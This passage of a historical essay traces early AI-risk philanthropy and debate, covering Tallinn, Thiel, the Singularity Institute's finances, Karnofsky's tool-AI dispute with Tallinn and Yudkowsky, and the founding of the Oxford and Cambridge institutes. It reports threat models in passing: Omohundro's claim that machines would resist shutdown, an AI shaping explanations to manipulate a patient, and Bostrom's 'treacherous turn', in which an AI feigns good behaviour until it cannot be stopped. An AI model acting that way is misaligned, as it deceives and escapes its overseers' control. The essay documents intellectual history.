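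Tallinn had much less luck with the rich. One of his first meetings after he took up the cause was with Thiel, he recalled in *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2020 Manifold interview. He brought a long list of things he might do, with recruiting other wealthy people near the top. Thiel told him there was no point. Tallinn tried anyway, and had "very little to show for it". The transcript gives the number of billionaires he talked to as about a thousand, which would have been most of those then alive, so he was either exaggerating or misheard. Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz did become interested, but independently of him.

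In the two successful cases, Thiel already wanted to fund long-range technology that universities ignored, and Tallinn had read the essays for pleasure and written to their author on his own initiative. Personal contact turned their interest into donations, but there is little sign that it could create interest in someone who lacked it. The network's survival depended on a few unusual people finding it.

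### The institute's money

Karnofsky's notes from his early 2011 interview give an unusually full account of the institute's finances, though most of the figures are rough estimates that its staff gave in conversation.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary of Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 |
| Salary of Michael Vassar, president | about $60,000 |
| Salary of Amy Willey, chief operating officer | about $50,000 |
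| Salary of Anna Salamon | $36,000 |
| Fellows programme, at about $15,000 a month | about $180,000 a year |
| Total spending | about $500,000 a year |
| Income over the past year | $500,000 to $700,000 |
| Of which from Thiel | $250,000 |

The four salaries come to $226,000, so Thiel's gift could have paid all of them. The salaries and the fellows together leave about $94,000 for everything else. Thiel supplied between 36 and 50 per cent of the year's income. Without him the institute would have had $250,000 to $450,000, and would have needed to cut its spending or find another donor.

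After the interview, Willey emailed a more exact figure for an earlier year, 2009, when the institute's gross receipts were $631,794. Gross receipts normally include ticket sales, and the 2009 Summit could have brought in several hundred thousand dollars before costs, so donations that year may have been much smaller than that total. Staff described the Summit as only slightly profitable.

Thiel had given at least $350,000 by early 2011, if we add the $250,000 to the sum Forbes reported in 2009. A commenter on *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* called him the institute's top donor throughout its history, which can't be true of the first few years but is plausible afterwards. Tallinn started with far smaller donations. He said in 2018 that he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects on existential risk over roughly ten years. He would give a little money to people who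 seemed clever and well-intentioned, and more if they stayed and became productive.

The institute also raised money through friendship on a smaller scale. Staff said that the fellows programme had "almost paid for itself" in donations.

### Living on a few donors

A small number of donors suited an organisation like this because they could decide quickly and didn't mind that the subject was unfashionable. Tallinn wrote his first cheque after one long conversation, without an application or a committee. A university department might have stayed away because AI researchers were silent on the subject, but neglect was part of the attraction for Thiel and Tallinn, since it meant their money would go further. Bad ideas are neglected too, so a donor who looks for neglect needs some other way to tell good ideas from bad ones.

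The institute's donors also tolerated a lot of experimentation. Staff admitted that they had changed direction often, and gave Yudkowsky's abandoned programming language, Flare, as an example. In 2011 Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. The panel was meant to show that some people are better at weighing evidence, and that the institute knew how to find them. A conventional funder of computer science probably would not have paid for that, or waited through a decade in which the main results were essays.

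The institute was vulnerable if a donor changed his mind. Thiel's account of 2015 shows that this could happen simply because the work had moved away from what he wanted. If he had lost interest in 2010, the institute might have lost half its staff. Tallinn later made the network less fragile by funding many groups, though several of them then depended on him. Both men also invested in DeepMind, so they were funding both the warnings about AI and its development.

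There was little outside review either. The staff were trying to publish in academic journals, partly for prestige, but their funding did not depend on it. They were wary of patents and commercial products because knowledge that helped people build AGI might be dangerous. A donor who already believed in the danger could see this caution as responsible, but it left anyone else with very little to examine.

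Karnofsky had asked for evidence that the institute's researchers could do something difficult, and the institute pointed to its donors instead. When he remarked that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few endorsed the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out, the staff answered that the two biggest names who did were probably Thiel and Tallinn, and told him about the search for a rebuttal. But Thiel wanted AI to arrive faster, and Tallinn had tested the institute's argument rather than its team's ability. Karnofsky decided that his best next step was to talk to Tallinn.

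## A sceptical funder examines the case: GiveWell and effective altruism, 2010 to 2016

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities whose results donors could check. That year Karnofsky also began meeting people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas. Many people in this circle later joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers.

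GiveWell's readers kept asking whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky looked into it, mostly in his own time, and published several of his conversations about it, so his change of mind is the best documented of the period. In 2012 he thought donors would do more good by not giving to the institute. By 2016 he called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

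### Looking for signs of competence

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, he accepted much of their case but doubted the team. He gave his own doubts little weight because he knew so little about AI. He gave more weight to the views of the better-qualified people he knew personally, who disagreed with the institute for the same reasons he did.

So he looked for evidence he could judge. He reasoned that if the staff had rare insight and unusually good judgement, they should be able to succeed at something difficult that outsiders would recognise, such as developing software for translation or speech recognition. Such work would also hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions.

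This was a fair test for people who thought they might build the first AGI themselves, as the institute's staff still did, but it was a worse test of their warning, because someone can be right about a danger without being able to write translation software. The staff said they were working to prove themselves and had no immediate plans for using more money. A project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but they didn't yet have the theory or the team for it.

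### The bomb

Karnofsky phoned Tallinn on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited paraphrase of the conversation, together with the emails they exchanged over the next six weeks.

Tallinn admitted that he did not know much about the institute's research. He valued the institute mainly for pointing out the problem, and wanted it to develop safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought designing such tools so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of everyone dying in an AI disaster at 10 per cent or more. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who can't wait for a better time to look for a cure.

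Amodei thought this comparison to defusing a bomb assumed far too much. He thought a company like Google or Facebook might change everyone's picture of intelligent systems within a few years. The ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI seemed so vague to him that they most likely "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". There might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they imagined, and the actions they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

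Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb. But he said that if nobody in the room knew anything about bombs, they would not help the bomb squad by thinking up suggestions, and they had other important problems to work on.

Tallinn answered that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so anyone who called the institute's work useless should have to prove it. That history is a good reason to expect machines much cleverer than people to change the world, but it doesn't show that anyone in 2011 knew how to prepare for them, which was what Amodei doubted. He was right that the technology would look different, since nobody writes out the goals of today's leading systems by hand. But researchers still work on whether an AI's goals match what people want, including at Amodei's own company.

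### An AI that only reports

Karnofsky then asked why a very intelligent machine would have to act at all. He imagined an AGI that worked like Google Maps, which may be much better than you at finding a route but doesn't drive your car. You would tell the AGI your goal, and it would predict the results of many possible actions, score them and show you the best one. You could ask about the plan, change your requirements or ignore its advice.

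Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered". The next day he wrote back that there were three possibilities:

1. The program can't predict what changes to its own code would do. In that case it isn't really more powerful than its makers, and there is no hard takeoff.
2. It can predict this better than its developers, and it makes the changes. This is the familiar intelligence explosion.
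3. It could improve itself but doesn't, perhaps because it has no drive to or because something prevents it.

Tallinn thought the last arrangement was unstable, because anyone could connect a simple "master" program that asked for the best action and carried it out. His example was a master program that kept asking which data to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

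Karnofsky agreed that such a machine would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because a greedy person could use it to take over the world. He didn't think research on Friendly AI would help with that, since a greedy person would ignore it. Tallinn conceded that the research would not help much by then, but he hoped it would make someone more likely to build a Friendly AI first.

Karnofsky and Tallinn spent most of June debating whether the part of the program that made predictions could be safe. Karnofsky sketched the code and saw nothing in it that would act on the world. He argued that people can imagine the results of an action without performing it, and that the machine could use the same method on better hardware. Tallinn thought Karnofsky had hidden every difficulty in that one component. He asked what would stop the machine from causing damage while it worked on a very hard question,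 such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

Karnofsky also doubted that a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because this seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. People had designed the methods used by most programs that outperformed humans, including the best chess programs, and he expected that to continue. This was a reasonable reading of the record in 2011, but developers later got broad abilities by training programs on huge collections of text, without simulating the world or first working out how human intelligence works.

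On 24 June Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's position. He thought Karnofsky was at least 99 per cent sure that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a more dangerous AI. To be 99 per cent sure of all three, Karnofsky would need to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each, given the ones before it. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

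Tallinn and Karnofsky largely agreed about timing. Tallinn gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AGI within twenty years, and Karnofsky found this reasonable. They still disagreed about how people would use a powerful machine and who had the burden of proof. Tallinn thought the institute's work was worthwhile unless someone could show that it was almost certainly irrelevant, while Karnofsky wanted some positive reason to expect that it would help.

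### Karnofsky's case against the institute

Over the next year Karnofsky tried the Google Maps idea on more people. He recalled in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) that the institute's supporters had no good answer to it, while friends in technical fields often found it intuitive. He began to suspect that it was why experts ignored the institute.

Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, that even a Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked a proof that the institute's design was safe. In his view, the institute would still be risking the world on a complicated theory that nobody had tested. He quoted the cryptographer Wei Dai, who had pointed out that mistakes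 still turn up in proofs of security after decades of research.

Karnofsky then distinguished "tools" from "agents". Both kinds of program work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent carries out the action, but a tool displays it, with its likely consequences, for a person to consider. He believed nearly all software could run as a tool. He thought a tool AGI would be much safer, and could even help people work out how to build a safe agent. He also thought the institute might be increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

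Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to AGI. He expected specialised programs to change the world first, and thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. Amodei had expressed the same doubt without giving a figure. Karnofsky's figure deserves some suspicion, because he had told Tallinn a year earlier that putting numbers on things he had little sense of could make his message less clear.

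The second half of the post was about the institute itself. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that their author can play. The institute's best-known supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views. Its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 it had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget for that year.

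Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, read a draft and replied that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this reply strongly in the institute's favour. He also said he found work on existential risk promising in general, and suggested that donors who cared about it put money aside until better organisations appeared.

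### Tiny probabilities

Many of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that it deserved money even if it had almost no chance of success, because the stakes were so high. He called this argument "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which a stranger demands your money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

He had already debated this in 2010 with Nick Beckstead, a young philosopher, in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*. Beckstead pointed out that voting can be sensible even though a single vote in a swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. A donor might likewise have a 1 in 10 million chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That cuts the risk by only one in a billion on average, but with seven billion people alive it would save an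 average of seven lives, before counting future generations.

Karnofsky would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He objected to arguments where he had no idea of the probability and was using a small number only because he couldn't bring himself to write zero. It also bothered him that such arguments would sound just as good whatever the facts were, and whoever was asking for the money.

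This is a good objection to the reasoning of many donors Karnofsky had met, but not to that of the institute's leaders. The staff had told him in 2011 that they rejected the argument too, and Yudkowsky later said that he gave an AI disaster a probability of more than 50 per cent. If he was right, the case for concern about AI risk did not depend on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous number of lives.

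### Yudkowsky's reply on tools

Yudkowsky himself answered Karnofsky's argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that "just make suggestions" sounds simple in English but hides most of the difficulty. Karnofsky's sketch had the program examine every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't examine every route, and a program that plans in the real world would need clever ways to find good options among far too many to check one by one.

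Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves the cube from any position in at most twenty moves. Running the brain's ordinary planning abilities on faster hardware would not have been enough. A planner that outdoes humanity would therefore have to do original research and write its own programs, which makes it much less like a map.

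The machine would also have to explain its plan. A chess computer's reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions that nobody can read. You could tell the machine to prefer plans that people understand, but then it would be choosing what to say for its effect on the reader. One LessWrong user imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine truthfully answers that he will soon die of it, because it predicts that he will kill himself on hearing this, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

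Yudkowsky disputed that most software waits for approval. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds because a human would be too slow. He added that Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and many others had thought about the problem without seeing tools as the obvious answer, so the institute could hardly be negligent for not having discussed them.

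Karnofsky responded with a more precise proposal based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its reward. Developers would use a practical version of AIXI to compute a plan, print the plan, and let people question and revise it before anyone acted. They could then learn from experiments. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's only information about the world is the signals it receives. Developers could set it to maximise a signal, but nobody knew how to make it pursue an outcome in the outside world, even in a very simple simulated one, so the plan it printed would be for the wrong goal.

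Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about explanations, because a person who can't follow the reasons for a plan is not much of a safeguard. He concluded that the world needed full-time specialists in such problems. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that his institute had the right ones. He left his colleagues to answer Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation.

Later AI systems partly supported both sides. The language models that companies released in the early 2020s mostly answered questions, and they had remarkably broad abilities for systems that showed little sign of pursuing their own goals. But developers soon connected them to other software and let them carry out long tasks, much as Tallinn had expected someone to do with his master program. The same model can serve as a tool or an agent, so its designers can't guarantee it will remain a tool.

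### Proofs or tests

Karnofsky continued to discuss the institute, now called MIRI, with technical friends. In October 2013 he brought two of them, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, to meet Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. He explained that the three friends kept telling each other that MIRI had a bad strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of the meeting.

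Amodei asked why a safe AI had to be safe in every part. He supposed that within ten or twenty years Google would build a program that could see about as well as a person, using statistical methods that nobody fully understood, and asked whether it would be unsafe to put that program into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to include it as long as it only supplied information, but he became nervous when a poorly understood component could decide how the AI should change itself.

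Steinhardt thought MIRI relied too much on formal proof and too little on statistical testing. Yudkowsky replied that test results apply only to cases like the ones tested. If you draw from the same barrel a thousand times without a failure, you can trust the next draw. But a machine that has passed its tests in simulation faces different conditions when it acts in the real world, especially if it has become far more intelligent in the meantime. Steinhardt doubted that a system that failed so easily outside its test conditions would work well enough to be dangerous.

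Muehlhauser admitted that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and specialised programs, built very differently from a system designed for safety from the start. Yudkowsky agreed that you probably couldn't add Friendliness to such a system afterwards. This was awkward for MIRI, which was working towards a kind of AI that it did not expect most developers to choose.

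### What changed Karnofsky's mind

By the time Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) talked again in January, Karnofsky was already willing to fund work on existential risks. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he started. Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures had. GiveWell advised Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky thought there was "not nearly enough funding" for such work, and he was ready to support it for that reason before he accepted MIRI's main claim about AI. He still considered AGI "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing".

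They disagreed more deeply about how well anyone can plan for the far future. Karnofsky thought that people had made progress mostly by doing useful things without knowing where they would lead. He compared economic growth to a giant wave that was worth pushing, and said that MIRI was worried about one fish in it. Muehlhauser feared that growth would speed up work on AGI more than work on safety, because many people can work on AGI at once, while safety work has to proceed step by step.

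Yudkowsky tried several thought experiments about the value of future generations, with little success. Karnofsky compared the world to a painting. He was sure he wanted the dirt cleaned off it, but not sure that a painting a thousand times larger would be a thousand times better. He said he would easily change his mind about whether people would ever settle other stars if the experts disagreed with him, and over the next year he changed his mind about AI in much the same way.

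In his Open Philanthropy account, Karnofsky put the most weight on the views of researchers. In 2012 he had assumed that every important topic has experts, and that experts who ignored MIRI must have good counterarguments. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it.

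Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 convinced him that no field of experts on the subject existed, and that there was nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

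He had known the main arguments for years, so new ones had little to do with his change of mind. Instead, he had revised his estimate of the chance that somebody had a good reply to them. This was a sound reason to drop his earlier objection, but, like Tallinn's search for a rebuttal, it is weak evidence that the danger is real.

Second, as AI progressed, Karnofsky learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get rewards. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and both methods produced systems whose reasoning was very hard to inspect. He had assumed the opposite on both points when he argued for tools over agents. This was evidence about the technology itself, and it was directly relevant to his dispute with Tallinn and Yudkowsky.

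Karnofsky called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. By 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, who had argued with him about tiny probabilities in 2010 and now worked for him. Shulman's reasoning had impressed him. He acknowledged that he trusted the community's arguments more as he came to think better of the community. The influence of friends is difficult to separate from that of researchers, because he learned much of what he knew about researchers' opinions from friends who worked with them.

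He remembered the reception of *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic step. But in June 2014, shortly before the book came out, he had already written that researchers' inactivity probably did not reflect "justified confidence that action is not needed now". The book may have confirmed a conclusion that his conversations in San Francisco had suggested.

### Effective altruism takes up the cause

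The movement around Karnofsky was changing at the same time as his views. Philosophers in Oxford had founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, mainly ones that fight global poverty. One of the founders, Toby Ord, also worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which grew out of Giving What We Can, later shared offices with the institute, so people working on malaria could easily talk to people working on extinction risk. LessWrong's readers were becoming interested in charity at about the same time, and in late 2010 the site held a contest for the best article on efficient giving.

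The two groups disagreed at first. When Karnofsky was asked about existential risk at the Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, he answered, as Muehlhauser and colleagues recalled, that astronomical stakes could be an excuse not to evaluate charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. Yudkowsky was "rather shocked". Most of what Yudkowsky knew about Karnofsky's views on existential risk came from that summit, and the long conversation in January was partly an attempt to understand them.

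In August 2015 the movement held a conference at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, where AI was one of the main topics. Elon Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares, MIRI's new director, discussed it on stage. Dylan Matthews, a *Vox* journalist who sympathised with effective altruism, came away worried that AI was starting to crowd out global poverty. He found it suspicious that a movement full of programmers had decided that the world most needed computer science research.

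Matthews also objected to calculating the expected number of lives saved. If 10⁵² people could live in the future, a donation that cuts the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁷ saves 10³⁵ lives on average, more than any other charity could save. A donation that cuts the risk by one part in 10⁶⁵ saves far less than one life on average. Matthews argued that no one can tell these two cases apart, so the calculation is useless as a guide to giving.

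The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that people should not invent such tiny probabilities, because it takes extraordinary knowledge to be that sure of anything. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that most people who worked on the problem thought the danger was fairly likely, so they were not relying on tiny chances. These replies are persuasive about the size of the danger but less so about the effect of one donation, which might be tiny even if the danger is large. Donors still had to ask, as Karnofsky had in 2011, whether the people they were funding could do anything about the danger.

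Matthews's suspicion about programmers was fair, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Most of the movement's money was still going to global health and poverty. But effective altruism gave AI risk a growing supply of young people, which Thiel and Tallinn could not provide. These people were looking for the most important problem to work on and were prepared to change careers for it.

### The first grants

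Open Philanthropy began as a project of GiveWell and drew most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna. In August 2015 it made its first large AI grant, giving about $1.2 million to a round of research grants that the Future of Life Institute was running with Musk's money. Karnofsky had hesitated because the attention that convinced him might have convinced other donors too, in which case the field would no longer need his help. Open Philanthropy studied the applications before deciding to contribute, and then hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. Dewey had worked with both the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to work for GiveWell.

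In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to a new centre for AI safety that Russell was setting up at Berkeley. It also gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about the quality of MIRI's technical research. The institute was spending about that much each year when Karnofsky first interviewed its staff.

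## How universities and well-known scientists gave the worry standing, 2005 to 2015

Karnofsky changed his mind partly because serious people praised *Superintelligence*, and partly because of what he heard about the Puerto Rico conference. The book and the conference both grew out of a small group of new institutes. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012. The Future of Life Institute, whose founders had ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed in 2014. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes each started after a philosopher got to know a man who had made his money from computers.

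### James Martin's gift to Oxford

Bostrom had joined the Extropians list in 1996, as a graduate student in London, and by 2003 he had a research post in Oxford's philosophy faculty. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports that another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told him that James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Martin was an information-technology entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books and lived on his own island in Bermuda. After hearing of the plan, Bostrom made the case for his own subjects to the university's development office.

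The institute's staff later told a more dramatic story. They said that Oxford liked to seat donors next to interesting academics at dinner, and that Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk until Martin was "blown away". Martin died in 2013. Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when, and he says there was no single turning point. The two men certainly met, but the story of a single decisive dinner may be a legend.

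Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put Martin's gift at £60 million, and Ough puts it at more than £70 million. The gift paid for a school of interdisciplinary research, because Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) reports that Bostrom's institute got £1.3 million from the school between 2006 and 2012, about 2 per cent of the gift. This money was enough for Bostrom and three researchers, at first for only three years.

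Little of their early work was about AI. A European Union grant paid them to study the ethics of human enhancement, and the reinsurance company Amlin later supplied a fifth of the institute's funding up to 2016 for work on risk in the insurance business. Sandberg, who worked at the institute from 2006 until it closed, recalls that staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". They also had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. The Singularity Institute was free of these obligations because its donors already cared about AI, but it lacked academic credentials. AI became a main subject at Oxford only around 2010, and the institute hired its first two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

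### The Cambridge centre

Huw Price met Jaan Tallinn in a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, on the way to a conference dinner. Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was about to move to Cambridge as professor of philosophy, and he already knew Martin Rees there. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) describes his role as a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to found a centre.

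Rees was a surprising ally, because he had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe". But he had worried for years about engineered diseases, and he could support a centre for existential risk in general without accepting Yudkowsky's argument. Under his influence, the centre also took up synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering. The wider range of subjects made it easier to recruit people like the Cambridge zoologist who told Price that he feared designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched.

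Price did not share all of Tallinn's pessimism, and he said he was no great expert in AI. He argued that biology had produced human intelligence under tight limits, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy a body can spare, and that machines would face different limits. He asked people who thought machines could never match us whether a machine could do what a fish does, then what an early mammal does, and so on. At whatever point they said no, they had to explain what biology did next that no machine could do. This argument works well against the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but it doesn't help predict when such AI will arrive, and most AI researchers who dismissed the danger did so because they thought it was far off.

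The founders were open about using Cambridge's name. Their founding statement, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, proposed to apply a little of the university's brainpower and scientific reputation to the problem. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price said it was an additional danger if researchers ignored such risks for "sociological reasons". He told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that the founders had filled the advisory board with extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". The physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers joined the board.

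For some time the centre had little besides its reputation. The founders announced it in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding, according to the 2013 *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Tallinn provided seed money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at Bostrom's institute, managed the new centre alongside his job in Oxford, and the two institutes applied together for a European grant. He later told Hebden that people wrongly imagined a university would give money to a centre because it had famous names. In April 2015 the centre still had no research team in place, though it had raised enough to hire three postdoctoral researchers that summer.

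### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom began writing a book about existential risks in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until he made it the whole book, *Superintelligence*. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) judged that the book's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the edges of academic life, and that it was not meant to be deeply original.

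Readers of LessWrong would have recognised most of those ideas. The intelligence explosion came from Good. Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky had argued that greater intelligence does not bring better values. He had also pointed out that a village idiot and a genius have nearly identical brains, so AI might progress slowly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a village idiot, but pass the genius almost at once. Bostrom used all of these ideas and also discussed Coherent Extrapolated Volition and Karnofsky's idea of tool AI.

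He added definitions, and he separated claims that the earlier debates had run together. On the speed of a takeoff, for example, he proposed that

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the machine does the work itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the rise in optimisation power, and intelligence grows by a constant amount in each period. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential, as in the calculation on Yudkowsky's website that reached infinity after four years. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued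 about recalcitrance for weeks without a word for it. The formula shows exactly what they disagreed about, but it doesn't settle their dispute, because nobody could measure the recalcitrance of a machine that didn't exist.

Bostrom also had an answer to Goertzel's plan of building early systems and watching how they behave. While an AI is weak, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because people will shut it down if it doesn't. People can therefore learn little from its good behaviour about what it will do once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called a switch to bad behaviour at that point a "treacherous turn". Goertzel himself had written in 2000 that a selfish program might learn to hide its selfishness. The argument applies only to a machine that understands its situation and plans ahead. Tests of simpler systems can still be informative, but it is hard to know when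 systems have advanced too far for the tests to be reliable.

The book also differed in tone. Bostrom wrote that many of its points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." He opened with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helpful owl, and who put off working out how to tame it. A reader who had found Yudkowsky overbearing could accept the argument from Bostrom without joining any group.

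The book was also much easier to find and cite. Goertzel had complained that no single document set out the whole case, and now Oxford University Press had published one. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the subject had belonged to "cranks", science fiction and retired physicists, and that academics stayed away because they didn't want to be confused with such people. A professor could assign or review a book by an Oxford philosopher without that risk, but not several hundred blog posts.

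*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* best-seller. Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates also recommended it. Ough reports that Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. At least one admirer already knew Bostrom. Khatchadourian mentions the moral philosopher Derek Parfit among those who thought the book important, and Ough reports that Bostrom and Sandberg had both lodged in Parfit's house.

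Many AI researchers remained unimpressed by the worry. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". He had thought about these questions decades earlier and decided they were too remote to think about productively. He told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about timescale, and he was probably right. Bostrom replied that working out how to control a superintelligence might take longer than building one, in which case waiting until AI was close would mean starting too late. But if AI was centuries away, people could wait a long time without losing much.

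### Stuart Russell and the 2014 article

Stuart Russell of Berkeley was the supporter AI researchers could least easily ignore, because he and Peter Norvig had written the textbook from which most of them had learned the subject. Its first edition, in 1995, included a short section on what would happen if AI succeeded. The third edition, published at the end of 2009, discussed Good's argument and cited Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky's ideas had thus gone from a mailing list to a university press book and then to the standard textbook, five years before *Superintelligence*. Either Russell or Norvig could have introduced them, since Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Summit.

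Russell's public involvement came later and seems to have grown in stages. In September 2013 he gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy of AI that Bostrom's institute hosted in Oxford. By May 2014 he was on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, according to an article on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website (Moss 2014).

Russell also drew on the history of physics to argue for taking the problem up early. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told this story to AI researchers who were sure that human-level AI was far off. It is a good warning against confident predictions that something can't be done, but it is only one case,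 which Russell chose because the expert was wrong, so it doesn't show how often experts are wrong in this way. His stronger argument was that companies were spending billions of dollars in the hope of a breakthrough, and as far as he knew nobody had shown that the problems Bostrom described were not real.

In April 2014 Russell published an article in the *Huffington Post* with Hawking and two other physicists, Max Tegmark of MIT and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. A later version, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), appeared in the *Independent* on 1 May. Using a new Johnny Depp film as their starting point, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". In the earlier version, which the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes, they imagined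 an alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that we would hardly reply that we'd leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how people were treating AI.

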